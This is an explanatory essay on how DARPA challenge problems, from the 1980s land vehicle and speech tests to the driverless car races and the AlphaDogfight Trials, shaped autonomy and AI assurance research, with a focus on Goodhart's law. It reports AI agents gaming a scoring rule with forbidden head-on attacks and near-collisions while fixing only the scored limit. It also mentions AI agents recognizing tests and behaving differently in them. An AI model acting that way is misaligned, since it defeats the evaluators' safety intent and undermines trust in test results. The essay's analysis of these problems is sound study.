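# How government challenge problems have shaped research on autonomy and AI assurance

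## What a government challenge problem is

A government challenge problem is a task that a public agency specifies in advance so that many teams can work on it and a judge can compare their results. The task may be a desert course for driverless vehicles, a set of recorded sentences for speech recognizers or a list of unanswered research questions. In the United States, the main user of this method is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a military agency that funds research through fixed-term programs. Since its 2004 race for driverless vehicles, DARPA has set such problems in robotics, air combat, computer security and machine learning.

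The method raises two questions for AI safety. One is whether it produced safety progress that outlasted the funding. The other is whether it drew researchers towards whatever a judge can measure and away from harder questions about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Both questions arise because an agency needs a measurable task to compare teams fairly, and teams that want to do well will work on what the agency measures.

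### How a DARPA program works

President Eisenhower founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), the agency had no laboratories of its own and about 100 program managers, who oversaw roughly $3 billion a year. Companies, universities, nonprofits and federal laboratories do the research under contract. DARPA calls these contractors performers.

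A DARPA program manager has unusual power. At the National Science Foundation, a civilian research funder, managers generally inherit their programs and must send proposals to peer review panels. A DARPA manager invents the program and, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, in effect chooses the projects and ends those that fail, and peer review is optional. The job lasts only three to five years. DARPA prints the departure date on the manager's identity badge, which DARPA (2016) cites as a sign of how much the agency values urgency.

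A DARPA program starts with an idea and the eight questions of the *Heilmeier Catechism*, named after the agency's director from 1975 to 1977. Most are questions any funder would ask, such as what is new, who cares and how much it will cost. The last is what mid-term and final "exams" will show success. A program manager therefore has to name a test before any funded team has started work, and this is one point where a preference for what can be measured can enter a program.

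If the agency's director and deputy director approve a program, DARPA publishes a call for proposals, or Broad Agency Announcement. The call sets the goals, and bidders decide how to meet them. In a 2016 call, for example, DARPA asked for a reusable booster that could carry more than 900 pounds to orbit ten times in ten days. The program manager then holds the winning bidders to milestones, and DARPA can stop funding the work when further results no longer seem worth the money.

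Many programs run in phases and have an outside evaluator test what the performers build. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) describes such a plan for a program on machine-learning systems that explain their decisions. In the first phase, each performer would work on a test problem it chose, while the evaluator drew up common problems and metrics. In the second phase, every performer would work on the common problems. The evaluator would also test existing machine-learning techniques to provide a baseline.

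### Four forms of challenge

Challenge problems take four main forms. They differ in who may enter, who judges and what the agency pays for.

| Form | Who may enter | Who judges | What the agency pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open prize | Almost anyone who can pass the qualifying rounds | Agency officials, under published rules | A result |
| Common task evaluation | Research groups that agree to run the same test | A neutral body that selects the test data and sets the scoring rules | Shared data and testing, often alongside research contracts |
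| Contract program with shared test cases | Teams whose proposals the agency accepts | An evaluator separate from the teams | Work, phase by phase |
| Published list of research questions | Researchers who meet the eligibility rules | A panel that reads proposals and reviews demonstrations | Selected projects |

An open prize reaches people who would never bid for a defense contract, which was one purpose of the 2004 race (DARPA, 2014). It also moves financial risk to the entrants. When no vehicle finished that race, DARPA kept the $1 million prize. DARPA describes challenges as most useful for technology that has already been developing for a while, so a field without working prototypes is a poor candidate.

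Under contracts, the government bears the risk. Gunning expected eight to twelve teams to build explainable systems, with each team receiving roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year whether or not it outperformed the others in the tests. Teams can then attempt work that nobody would finance in the hope of a prize. The boundary between contracts and prize competitions is loose, though. Gunning also asked bidders to think of test problems that might grow into an open international competition.

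An agency can publish a list of problems without knowing in advance how to score the answers, so the list can cover subjects for which no good test exists. AI Forge, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched in 2026, works this way. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes 12-month awards open only to US universities and military academies, a governing council that chooses the teams, and a first-cycle budget cap of $1.5 million. Results from a published list are hard to compare because each team has a large say in what counts as an answer.

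### Where the method came from

DARPA used challenge problems in AI well before the 2004 race. Two efforts from the 1980s, which turned out very differently, were part of the program laid out in the agency's *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan to spend about $600 million on machine intelligence in five years. The planners picked three military applications: an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a battle management system for an aircraft carrier group. Each was supposed to "pull" the research along by requiring more than existing technology could deliver, and a series of public demonstrations would mark the progress.

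The Autonomous Land Vehicle was an eight-wheeled machine that the aerospace company Martin Marietta built around a video camera and a laser scanner. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives the original targets for road driving as up to 10 km/h in 1985, rising to 80 km/h by 1990. In 1985 the vehicle covered one kilometer at an average of 3 km/h. A year later it managed 10 km/h over four kilometers, and in 1987 it reached 20 km/h and steered around obstacles on the road. These were large gains for the time, since outdoor robots of the previous decade had needed hours to travel the length of a room.

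But the demonstrations also got in the way of research. *Strategic Computing*, Roland's (2002) history of the program, calls this the "tyranny of the demonstration". The vehicle was meant to serve university researchers as a test bed, but Martin Marietta's engineers were too busy preparing for the next demonstration to set up risky experiments. In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, they ran more than 400 tests, 60 of them over the entire track. They favored software that would get the vehicle through the demonstration. One road-following program assumed that the ground was perfectly flat. Another contractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so it could not be tested even in a parking lot.

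The vehicle could reliably detect obstacles only if they stood about two to three feet high, and the organizers made the cross-country trials easier by picking routes without smaller ones. The National Research Council concluded that the speeds from these trials did not indicate how the vehicle would perform on unknown terrain. In November 1987, the day after a successful demonstration, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University told a review panel at the test site that the program was "too much demo-driven". The army, the program's intended customer, had never shown much interest, and DARPA dropped the milestones and canceled the program the following April.

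Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile built its own van for slow, unglamorous experiments, at first driving it at ten centimeters a second. The university's researchers also produced ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer by watching a person drive. In 1991 ALVINN passed 80 km/h, the speed DARPA had planned to reach by 1990, but outside the program that had set that target. This is decent evidence that the demonstrations crowded out better ideas. It isn't conclusive, because the National Research Council says ALVINN came too late for the land vehicle to use, and faster computers helped everyone.

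Doddington recalls in *CSR Corpus Development* that shared recordings and shared evaluation were central to DARPA's speech recognition program from the beginning. The March 1987 test is an example. Engineers at the company BBN wrote 2,200 sentences on a single subject, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading sentences from that set. The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian government laboratory, then chose ten sentences from each of ten people to test systems meant to understand any speaker, and 25 sentences from each of four people to test systems tuned to a known voice.

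*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) records the rules. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right and added none. Teams had to report results for all 100 sentences, including any their software failed on. They ran each test twice, once with a grammar that narrowed down the possible next word and once without, which left the system to choose among roughly a thousand words at every step. The judging was not yet fully neutral, because each team could use its own scoring software if it met the common requirements. The teams then sent their results to the Bureau for detailed analysis.

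These tests were the start of the common task method, in which researchers organize their work around shared data, a fixed score and a neutral judge. Roland counts speech recognition among the few parts of Strategic Computing that met their numerical goals and led to an application, and credits better computer hardware for part of the success. Still, the tests let two speech teams run the same sentences and see whose method made fewer mistakes. The land vehicle had only one builder, so a good performance revealed little about which ideas were responsible.

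Even so, the speech scores did not show how slowly the systems ran. When three people visited the laboratories in 1987 to read sentences aloud, the systems recognized only three to five sentences in half an hour while the speaker waited. The rest had to be processed later, off-line. The organizers also could not keep the test sentences new to the researchers. Pallett warned that researchers who kept returning to the same sentences to compare techniques were in effect training on the test. Some teams had already fitted their grammars to the full set of 2,200 sentences, including the test sentences.

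### Assurance, alignment and proxies

Assurance means evidence and argument that justify confidence in how a system will behave in a stated setting. For example, passengers can trust an elevator because an inspector has tested the brakes and someone has calculated how much weight the cables can bear. That confidence is justified only if the load is within the posted limit and the elevator is still in the condition in which it was inspected.

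Alignment concerns the goals a system pursues. A child promised a reward for getting the toys off the floor may push them all under the bed, which follows the parent's words but not their intent. AI researchers use the term goal misspecification for the equivalent fault in a machine's objective. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) pairs it with goal misgeneralization, in which behavior that worked during training goes badly wrong in a new situation. Goal misgeneralization is especially hard to test for, because the system may do everything right until it leaves the conditions that the test covers.

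A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. For example, the authorities want to know whether a person will drive safely for years, in all weather and with friends in the car, but they judge this from a half-hour driving test.

Proxies are unavoidable, and many are good. They tend to get worse once people have a reason to aim at them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In its usual short form, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Suppose that a learner's score on the driving test is the sum of two parts:

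*score = driving skill + familiarity with this particular test*

If few learners prepare specially for a driving test, they differ little in how well they know the streets it uses, and the score mostly reflects skill. Once a license depends on the score, learners will put their effort wherever it earns the most points. Practicing the streets around the test center takes less effort than becoming a better driver, so scores can rise while skill stays the same. Picking winners adds to the problem, because the top scorer among a hundred candidates is likely to be skilled but also likely to have had a route that happened to suit them.

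The 60 rehearsals of the land vehicle's track and the grammars fitted to BBN's sentences both raise the second part of the sum. An organizer can make familiarity harder to acquire by keeping test items secret or changing them every year, but this doesn't help with conditions the test leaves out. Fresh recordings of people reading prepared sentences don't show how a recognizer copes with ordinary conversation, and a secret set of road obstacles would not have prepared the land vehicle for ditches that the organizers never thought to include. Alignment is an extreme case because it covers behavior in situations that nobody has tested. A capable AI agent may also recognize a test and behave differently in it, a problem that DARPA acknowledges on its own list.

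### Three tests of lasting progress

A high score at the final event is thus weak evidence of lasting safety progress. Three tests give a better indication.

1. People still use the result years after the funding ended.
2. A standard, a regulator or a deployed system relies on it.
3. It reduces harm and does not only add capability.

The first two tests are close to what DARPA means by transition, the passage of a program's results into products, standards or regular use. The delay can be as long as five or ten years, according to Matt Hepburn, a program manager whom DARPA quotes, by which time the manager who started the program has usually left. The surest route to transition is for a military service to take over the funding. Managers also value the communities that their programs leave behind, with some reason, since people who met through a program may go on to build the product. A community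 counts under the first test only if its members are still working on the safety problem, not if they have just stayed in touch or moved on to making faster vehicles.

The third test is harder to apply, and wide adoption does not show that a project has passed it. One DARPA manager developed a small sensor to record the pressure waves that cause brain injuries in soldiers near explosions. Special forces personnel told him they would never wear his first design. He changed it, and US forces were soon wearing 10,000 of the sensors. That is a real deployment, but whether it reduced harm depends on what doctors and commanders did with the readings.

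Capability and safety also overlap in autonomous systems. A vehicle that sees the road better will probably crash less often on a given trip, but its owners may also run it faster or send it to places where they would not have risked the older model. To pass the third test, a result needs evidence that it led to fewer accidents or intrusions in actual use than there would have been without it, or at least that it lets operators catch a dangerous failure they previously could not.

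## The desert and city races for driverless vehicles

Between 2004 and 2007 DARPA staged three races for driverless vehicles, two in the Mojave Desert and one on the streets of a closed air force base. Congress had called for a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. According to Chris Urmson, who competed in the races for Carnegie Mellon and later worked on Google's cars, the National Research Council judged in 2002 that the military could not meet this goal (*Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2015). DARPA responded by offering a prize.

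| Race | Course | Starters | Finishers | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | None (best run about 7 miles) | $1 million, unclaimed |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, of which 4 met the ten-hour limit | $2 million, Stanford |
| November 2007 | 60 miles of streets, with traffic | 11 | 6 | $2 million, Carnegie Mellon |

### Rules and results

An early version of DARPA's *Rules* for the 2004 race offered the whole prize to the fastest team to finish in under ten hours. Teams paid for their own vehicles. Each vehicle had to drive itself through a corridor defined by GPS waypoints and was disqualified if it crossed the edge. DARPA also anticipated that a team might win in a way that taught the agency nothing, for example with an enormous machine that flattened everything in its path. The chief judge could therefore change the rules to exclude anyone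 who tried to win "without demonstrating the desired technical achievement".

No vehicle came close to finishing DARPA's first desert race in 2004. More than 100 teams applied, and 15 vehicles started. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm got farthest, but its run ended when it took a hairpin bend too fast. Another vehicle hit a fence, one reversed when it came to some sagebrush, and some never moved.

DARPA doubled the prize and held another race 19 months later. DARPA (2006) told Congress that it had received 195 applications. Its staff watched videos from 136 teams, visited 118 of them to test their vehicles on a 200-meter course, and put 43 through eight days of trials at a California speedway. Twenty-three vehicles raced. Stanford's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm. The last finisher was TerraMax, a huge truck that stayed in the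 desert overnight because DARPA stopped it at sunset. DARPA spent about $7.8 million on running the event, in addition to the prize.

Teams that scored well in the videos, visits and trials also tended to do well in the race, and DARPA took this as proof that its selection methods were valid. The methods were valid for picking good desert racers, but the correlation doesn't show that a good desert racer would do well anywhere else.

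The Urban Challenge of 2007 added traffic. Of 89 teams that applied, DARPA invited 35 to the qualifying trials and let 11 into the final. The robots shared the roads with each other and with 30 Ford sedans driven by professionals, and had to follow California's driving rules. DARPA gave time penalties for dangerous or mistaken driving. Carnegie Mellon's Boss, a modified Chevrolet Tahoe, won ahead of Stanford and Virginia Tech. Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009) note in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* that DARPA now gave some teams research contracts, but the funding was limited enough that they still sought corporate sponsors.

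### What the desert course rewarded

DARPA told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could drive the entire course, so Stanford concluded that the race was a software problem. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) explains how the team solved it. Two hours before the start, each team received a file of 2,935 waypoints with the corridor width and speed limit for each stretch. Since the file set the route, the software's task was to quickly find the drivable strip inside a corridor between 3 and 30 meters wide.

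Stanley had five laser range finders on its roof, tilted at different angles to scan the ground ahead. A range finder measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse, a technique known as lidar. As the car moved, the software combined these measurements into a three-dimensional cloud of points. The simplest way to find an obstacle is to look for two neighboring points whose heights differ by more than a threshold such as 15 centimeters.

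On a bouncing car this rule worked badly. The lasers hit the ground up to 30 meters away, so an error of less than half a degree in the car's estimated tilt could make flat ground look like a wall. When the team tried the rule on terrain that it knew to be drivable, the software marked 12.6% of it as obstacles. The errors had a pattern, however. They grew with the time between the two measurements, because the estimate of the car's position drifted. The team therefore replaced the fixed rule with a test of probability:

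*P(|z₁ − z₂| > δ) > α*

Here *z₁* and *z₂* are the two measured heights, *δ* is the height threshold and *α* is the probability above which the software reported an obstacle, such as 0.05. The software assumed that uncertainty in the height difference, measured as variance, grew in proportion to the time between measurements. A large height difference was therefore stronger evidence of an obstacle when the two points were scanned closer together in time.

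The team set the test's parameters using human driving. A person drove only over clear ground, and the software labeled the strip under the wheels as drivable and the strips on either side as obstacles, then adjusted the parameters to match those labels. The false alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN had learned to steer in a similar way.

The lasers also limited Stanley's speed. They could detect obstacles out to about 22 meters, which was far enough for 25 mph, but the team estimated that Stanley needed to reach 35 mph, so it added a camera. The software learned the color of a patch of good road that the lasers had identified just ahead, then looked for the same color farther away, often out to 70 meters. If the camera showed no clear road for the next 40 meters, Stanley slowed to 25 mph. Thrun and colleagues calculate that without the camera Stanley would have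 needed about 7 hours and 5 minutes and might have lost to Sandstorm.

Prior maps also helped. DARPA supplied only a rough route, and several of the successful teams added detail from other public sources, including aerial images. Urmson describes combining maps with live sensor data as new at the time. Maps alone were not enough, however. On Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow mountain road with a sheer drop on one side, Stanley drove an average of 66 centimeters to the right of the corridor's center line. Its builders suspect that following the center line would have taken it over the edge in many places.

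The race also influenced what the team left out. Stanley carried radar that was very good at detecting large obstacles such as abandoned vehicles, but the radar's software kept causing problems during the qualifying trials, sometimes stalling the computer that received the data. The team had also seen that large obstacles were unlikely on the fast sections and that the camera would probably detect any that appeared, so it switched the radar off. That was a sensible choice for finishing this course, but it would be a much worse one on a highway, where a car may well come across a stopped truck.

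### Other traffic

In the 2005 race, the vehicles barely had to deal with moving traffic. When Stanley caught up with H1ghlander, a Carnegie Mellon entry, DARPA paused H1ghlander so that Stanley could pass it as a stationary object. The Urban Challenge removed this help. In its qualifying trials, vehicles had to merge into a stream of moving cars on one course, and stay in their lane, squeeze past parked cars and park on another. A third course consisted largely of four-way stops.

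The rule for a four-way stop is simple but hard to program. The vehicle has to detect every car already waiting, record the order in which they arrived, and let each of them go first. Cornell's software kept a queue of the vehicles with precedence, but a queue can go wrong if a sensor loses sight of a car for a moment. This happened to MIT's vehicle, Talos, in an early test, when its software lost track of a waiting car, found it again and gave it a new identification number. The car now appeared to have arrived last, so Talos went out of turn.

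The rules therefore rewarded teams whose vehicles could sense their surroundings in every direction. Many of Stanley's successors carried a new spinning Velodyne sensor whose 64 lasers took more than a million distance measurements a second. Boss also had two pods above its front doors, each with a radar and a lidar, which the software could turn to look down a side road (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008, *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*). Maps became more useful too, because a vehicle that knew where the lanes went could predict where other cars were likely to go.

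DARPA published the map of the roads before the final but kept each robot's mission secret until five minutes before it set off, so teams could not rehearse the exact route. But they had spent eight days on the qualifying courses and had built what they learned there into their software.

### Remote stops and a collision

DARPA protected people mainly by keeping them away from the robots and making sure the robots could be stopped remotely. Every robot in the final had to carry a radio-controlled emergency stop, and a chase car followed each one. The chase car's driver could pause the robot or, in extreme cases, kill its engine. The professional drivers in the Ford sedans had safety cages, racing seats and fire systems. According to DARPA, robots hit only one of the traffic cars during the eight days of qualifying. In the final, officials stopped TerraMax just before it drove into a building.

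These precautions worked, but they make the safety record hard to interpret. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) lists seven collisions or close calls between robots during the final. Two ended in contact. In at least three of the other five, DARPA staff paused the vehicles, so the outcome partly reflects the staff's judgment. One of the close calls arose from a pause. Officials stopped a robot in the lane that another was already moving into, and then had to stop the second one too.

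The collision that gave the study its title happened about four and a half hours into the race. Cornell's vehicle, Skynet, reached an intersection and braked for an obstacle that didn't exist. It backed up, tried again and got stuck. Talos came up from behind and pulled out to pass. Talos's software treated an object as moving only above 3 meters per second, because slower readings were often noise. Skynet started forward at about half that speed, so Talos did not predict where it would go. Talos cut back to the right and the two vehicles hit each other at walking pace, but both finished the race.

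The earlier tests partly explain the crash. MIT's software had once tried to identify vehicles, but after the mistake at the four-way stop, the team had it sort objects only into moving and stationary. That scheme had no category for a stopped car that was about to move. Both robots also moved quickly to get inside their lane. Fletcher and colleagues trace this behavior to situations like the merging trial, where a slow robot would face heavy oncoming traffic, but the road at the collision site was one-way. This is good evidence that tuning a vehicle for a test can make it less safe elsewhere, although a programming bug and several other design choices also contributed to the crash.

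The course left out much of ordinary driving, including pedestrians and cyclists. The only human drivers were professionals who knew which cars were robots. They couldn't make eye contact with the robots, so they watched the front wheels for signs of their next move. In *Toward Robotic Cars*, Thrun, who led the Stanford team, lists changes such as moved lanes and construction zones among the rare events that none of the races addressed. He considered the 2007 vehicles "still far too unreliable for practical use".

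### How many miles would be enough?

DARPA told Congress that the 2005 race had shown "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at useful speeds and distances. Showing that a vehicle will do so reliably takes far more evidence than the single success needed to show that it is possible.

Suppose that a vehicle has the same small chance *p* of crashing in every mile, and that one mile has no effect on the next. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a crash is

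*(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)*

A vehicle with a crash rate of *p* per mile or worse has at most about a 5% chance of driving 3/*p* miles without a crash. If a vehicle does drive that far without one, the tester can reject that rate with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A vehicle needs about 3*N* miles without a crash to support a claim of no more than one crash in *N* miles.

Stanley's team measured the average distance between "catastrophic failures", meaning moments when a human driver had to take over. That distance rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles the following July. Before the qualifying trials, Stanley drove its last 418 miles without a failure. By the rule of three, this supports a claim of at most one failure in about 140 miles. But a vehicle that failed exactly that often would finish a 132-mile race only about 39% of the time, so even this excellent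 test record did not rule out that Stanley was more likely to fail than to finish.

Public roads set a much higher standard than the races did. The United States has nearly 6 million traffic accidents and 42,000 traffic deaths a year, according to Thrun's article. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so there is about one accident per 500,000 miles and one death per 70 million.

| Claim to support at 95% confidence | Failure-free miles needed |
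|---|---|
| No more than one failure per 132-mile desert race | About 400 |
| No more accidents than human drivers | About 1.5 million |
| No more deaths than human drivers | About 210 million |

The six finishers of the Urban Challenge drove about 360 miles in total. Supporting even the claim about accidents would take more than 4,000 such races without an accident. The actual race had two collisions between robots in at most 660 miles, though at speeds so low that accident statistics would leave out many similar bumps between human drivers.

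The calculation favors the vehicles because it assumes that the test miles resemble the miles driven later. Laps around an air force base would not show how a car behaves near a child on a bicycle, no matter how many the car drove. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, but developers change it constantly.

### From the races to industry

The most influential piece of hardware was a rotating lidar built by Team DAD of Morgan Hill, California, which placed only 12th in 2005, after 26 miles. The lidar had 64 lasers and scanned all the way around the vehicle. DARPA's report to Congress mentioned it among the technical innovations and noted that the team was looking for military customers. Its builder, David Hall of Velodyne, turned the idea into the sensor that leading teams used in 2007. *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the sensor cost $75,000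 and became the industry standard, and that competition has since brought the price of lidar down to a few hundred dollars.

Researchers from the races, like the sensor, went directly into industry. Thrun launched Google's self-driving project in 2009, and Urmson joined it. By 2014 its cars had driven more than 700,000 miles on public roads, using detailed maps, lidar and machine learning in ways that Urmson traces to the races. The project later became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The races also brought universities together with General Motors, Volkswagen, Caterpillar and other companies that supplied vehicles, engineers and money.

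Military use developed more slowly. Oshkosh, the company behind TerraMax, demonstrated a driverless supply truck to the army in January 2006 and later developed a version for the Marine Corps. Torc Robotics, part of the Virginia Tech effort in 2007, also worked on vehicles for the Marines. Yet the armed forces missed the 2015 goal that had prompted the races, and the technology came into regular use mostly outside the military.

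Some of this might have happened anyway, because driverless cars were not new in 2004. Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues in Germany had built cars that followed roads by camera in the 1980s, and in 1995 one of their cars drove from Munich to Denmark and back, mostly under computer control. By 1997 American vehicles had covered thousands of miles with automated steering and an early forward-looking radar. On this view, the races brought publicity and money to an idea that others had already shown was feasible. ALVINN's influence on Stanley supports this view.

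Urmson replies that the earlier work had stalled. After a successful highway demonstration in 1997, research funding shifted towards the military, while carmakers slowly commercialized aids such as lane keeping. The announcement of the races in 2003 "reenergized" the field. The earlier cars had also driven mainly on highways, where the road is easiest to follow, with a person at the wheel who could take over, while DARPA's entrants had to deal with every problem themselves or stop. Urmson took part in the races and built a career on what followed, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the movement of people and sensors from the races to Google is documented. The races probably brought driverless taxis forward by some years, though they didn't originate the idea.

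### Where today's safety evidence comes from

Evidence on whether driverless cars are safe now comes mostly from public roads. By June 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 96 million miles with no one at the wheel. Buntz notes that Waymo reports 79% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off than human drivers would have had over that distance. No race could provide this evidence of less harm in actual use, but its strength depends on whether the human benchmark comes from similar streets.

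At the average American rate from Thrun's figures, human drivers would have had about 190 accidents over 96 million miles, so a large difference in common crashes would stand out. They would have caused only one or two deaths, so it would be hard to tell from the death count whether a fleet was somewhat more or less likely than people to cause fatal accidents.

Regulators provide a second source of evidence. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. California requires permits for driverless cars, and in October 2023 it suspended those of Cruise, a General Motors company, after one of its driverless cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver had knocked her into the car's path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.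 DARPA's course had included neither pedestrians nor such a rare sequence of events.

Developers can count crashes only after cars are on the road, so they also need an argument for deploying the cars. UL 4600, a standard published in 2020, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A safety case can include test miles and an analysis of hazards that the vehicle has never met. DARPA asked entrants for a technical paper and a working vehicle, but neither a safety case nor an estimated crash rate affected the finishing order.

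The races thus contributed a good deal to today's driverless cars but rather little to the methods of judging their safety. Stanford's count of miles between human interventions is, however, much like the figures that California later required from companies testing cars with safety drivers. The study by Fletcher and colleagues is even closer to good safety practice. Two rival teams compared their logs, published the causes of their crash and separated simple bugs from design flaws, although they did this after the race, when it could no longer affect anyone's score.

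## Simulated dogfights and the move to real aircraft

DARPA's work on air combat gave the agency a chance to correct a flawed test, which the last driverless car race did not. In August 2020, an AI agent won all five simulated dogfights against an F-16 pilot, using head-on attacks that training rules forbid to human pilots. The scoring did not account for those rules, but they were part of the test three years later, when agents from the same line of research flew a real F-16 against a human pilot.

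The simulated dogfights and the later flights in real aircraft both belong to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA program meant to increase pilots' trust in combat autonomy. Its challenge problem is the dogfight, a close-range fight between fighter aircraft. DARPA hopes that software will do the flying while the pilot commands a team of drones. The 2020 contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, was an inexpensive way to test whether the idea was promising before the main program put software into aircraft.

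DARPA picked eight teams, from small companies to the defense giant Lockheed Martin. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator, wrote practice opponents and evaluated the entries. There was no prize money, but *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the laboratory's own account, credits the competition itself with motivating the teams.

### How an agent won a fight

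The simulator used an open-source model of how an F-16 flies. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up from the perspective of Lockheed's team, which came second. An agent could act 50 times per simulated second, adjusting the throttle and the surfaces that steer the aircraft. It received the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft with no sensor noise. A real pilot has to get much of this information by looking over a shoulder or reading a radar display.

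The aircraft had no simulated bullets. An agent did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, that extended from its own nose. The damage per second depended on the distance *d* in feet:

*damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500, for d between 500 and 3,000*

An agent did no damage outside that range, and it did damage two and a half times as fast from 500 feet away as from 2,000. It won when the opponent's health reached zero or the opponent dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet, known as the hard deck. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

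Heron Systems, the small company that won the contest, and Lockheed both used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. But an untrained agent almost never points its nose within a degree of its opponent, so it almost never earns a reward. Lockheed's team therefore added smaller rewards for useful steps, such as closing in from behind. DeMay and colleagues warn that such rewards tend to encourage behavior that the designers did not intend.

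Lockheed trained three separate networks and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. One of the three learned to get behind an opponent and stay there. The other two were "shooters", and part of their reward depended on aim:

*reward = −(θ / 180)^(4/9)*

Here *θ* is the angle in degrees between the agent's nose and the opponent. The formula doesn't depend on which way the opponent is facing, so the shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Lockheed added a penalty for getting too close only to the network that chased from behind, to stop it from overshooting. The rewards for the network that chose among the three closely followed the official damage score.

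Heron trained its agent for about five weeks, in billions of fights against a league of 102 other agents that flew in different ways. At the first trial, in November 2019, the teams' agents could barely fly. In the August 2020 final, Heron beat Lockheed by 16 kills to 4 and then faced a pilot, call sign Banger, who had graduated from the air force's F-16 weapons instructor course. Heron's agent won all five fights, mostly within moments of the aircraft meeting. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one company's software.

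### Why the forbidden attack scored points

Training rules for fighter pilots keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and limit gun attacks to angles of 135 degrees or less, where 180 degrees is head-on. Aviation Week's article on the final, *DARPA*, quotes the program manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, as saying both aircraft "were violating routinely". The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. The distance rule also makes some sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

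The scoring made head-on attacks worthwhile. A head-on shot did as much damage as a shot from behind at the same distance, and an agent could take it almost immediately, without a long turning fight to get behind the opponent. There was also no penalty for nearly colliding. Attacking head-on exposed the attacker to return fire, but Heron's agent had the steadier aim. Ben Bell, the agent's lead developer, described head-on passes against Lockheed in which both aircraft were doing damage. Heron gained whenever Lockheed's nose drifted off target for a fraction of a second.

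The hard deck, by comparison, did affect the score. In earlier trials, Heron's agents broke through it in almost half of the situations where they were defending, which lost them fights. Heron worked on the problem, and the agent stayed above the hard deck even when Banger took the last fight down towards it. Both limits exist to prevent crashes, but Heron fixed the one that affected the score, which is consistent with Goodhart's law.

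Banger argued that the training rules had left him with habits the AI could exploit, because he was uncomfortable flying into positions where he might hit something. The 5–0 result thus partly reflects the AI's greater willingness to risk a collision, as well as a difference in skill. Other conditions favored Banger, since he did not have to endure the physical strain of hard turns and could adapt between fights, while the AI could not.

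One defense of the trial is that training rules do not apply in war. Banger himself said he would love an autonomous aircraft to take that shot at an enemy. That fairly answers anyone who calls the tactic simply a mistake, but it does not help a pilot who has to practice alongside such an aircraft in peacetime, which ACE was supposed to make pilots willing to do.

A better defense is that DARPA had asked narrower questions. According to DeMay and colleagues, the trials were meant to test whether AI could learn to dogfight, whether companies outside the usual defense industry would take part, and whether a contest would speed up the work. The missing rules hardly affect the answers to those questions. Justin Mock, a DARPA commentator at the event, kept his claim suitably limited, saying in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) that "in this limited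 area, in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works". David Honey, the agency's acting deputy director, went further and declared the tools ready for weapons designers to use, a claim that a simulation with perfect information and no separation rule could not support.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses to imitate other aircraft. ACE agents first flew it in December 2022. By September 2023 the team had completed 21 test flights, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Two pilots stayed on board for safety. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, by then the program manager, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the pilots never had to take control away from an agent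 in the flights leading up to the dogfights.

Software that works in a simulator may not work elsewhere. Lockheed's team found that the same agent produced slightly different outputs from the same inputs on different graphics chips. The differences were around a millionth, but at 50 actions a second they grew enough to sometimes turn a win into a loss. The team solved this by cutting off the extra decimal places. An aircraft differs from its simulator in far larger ways that rounding can't fix.

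The developers also had to add rules that the simulation had lacked. The agent that won in 2020 had not yet learned to follow the rules that keep pilots safe (Washington Times, 2024). Early simulations let an agent turn hard enough to break the aircraft, so the developers added structural limits before the live flights.

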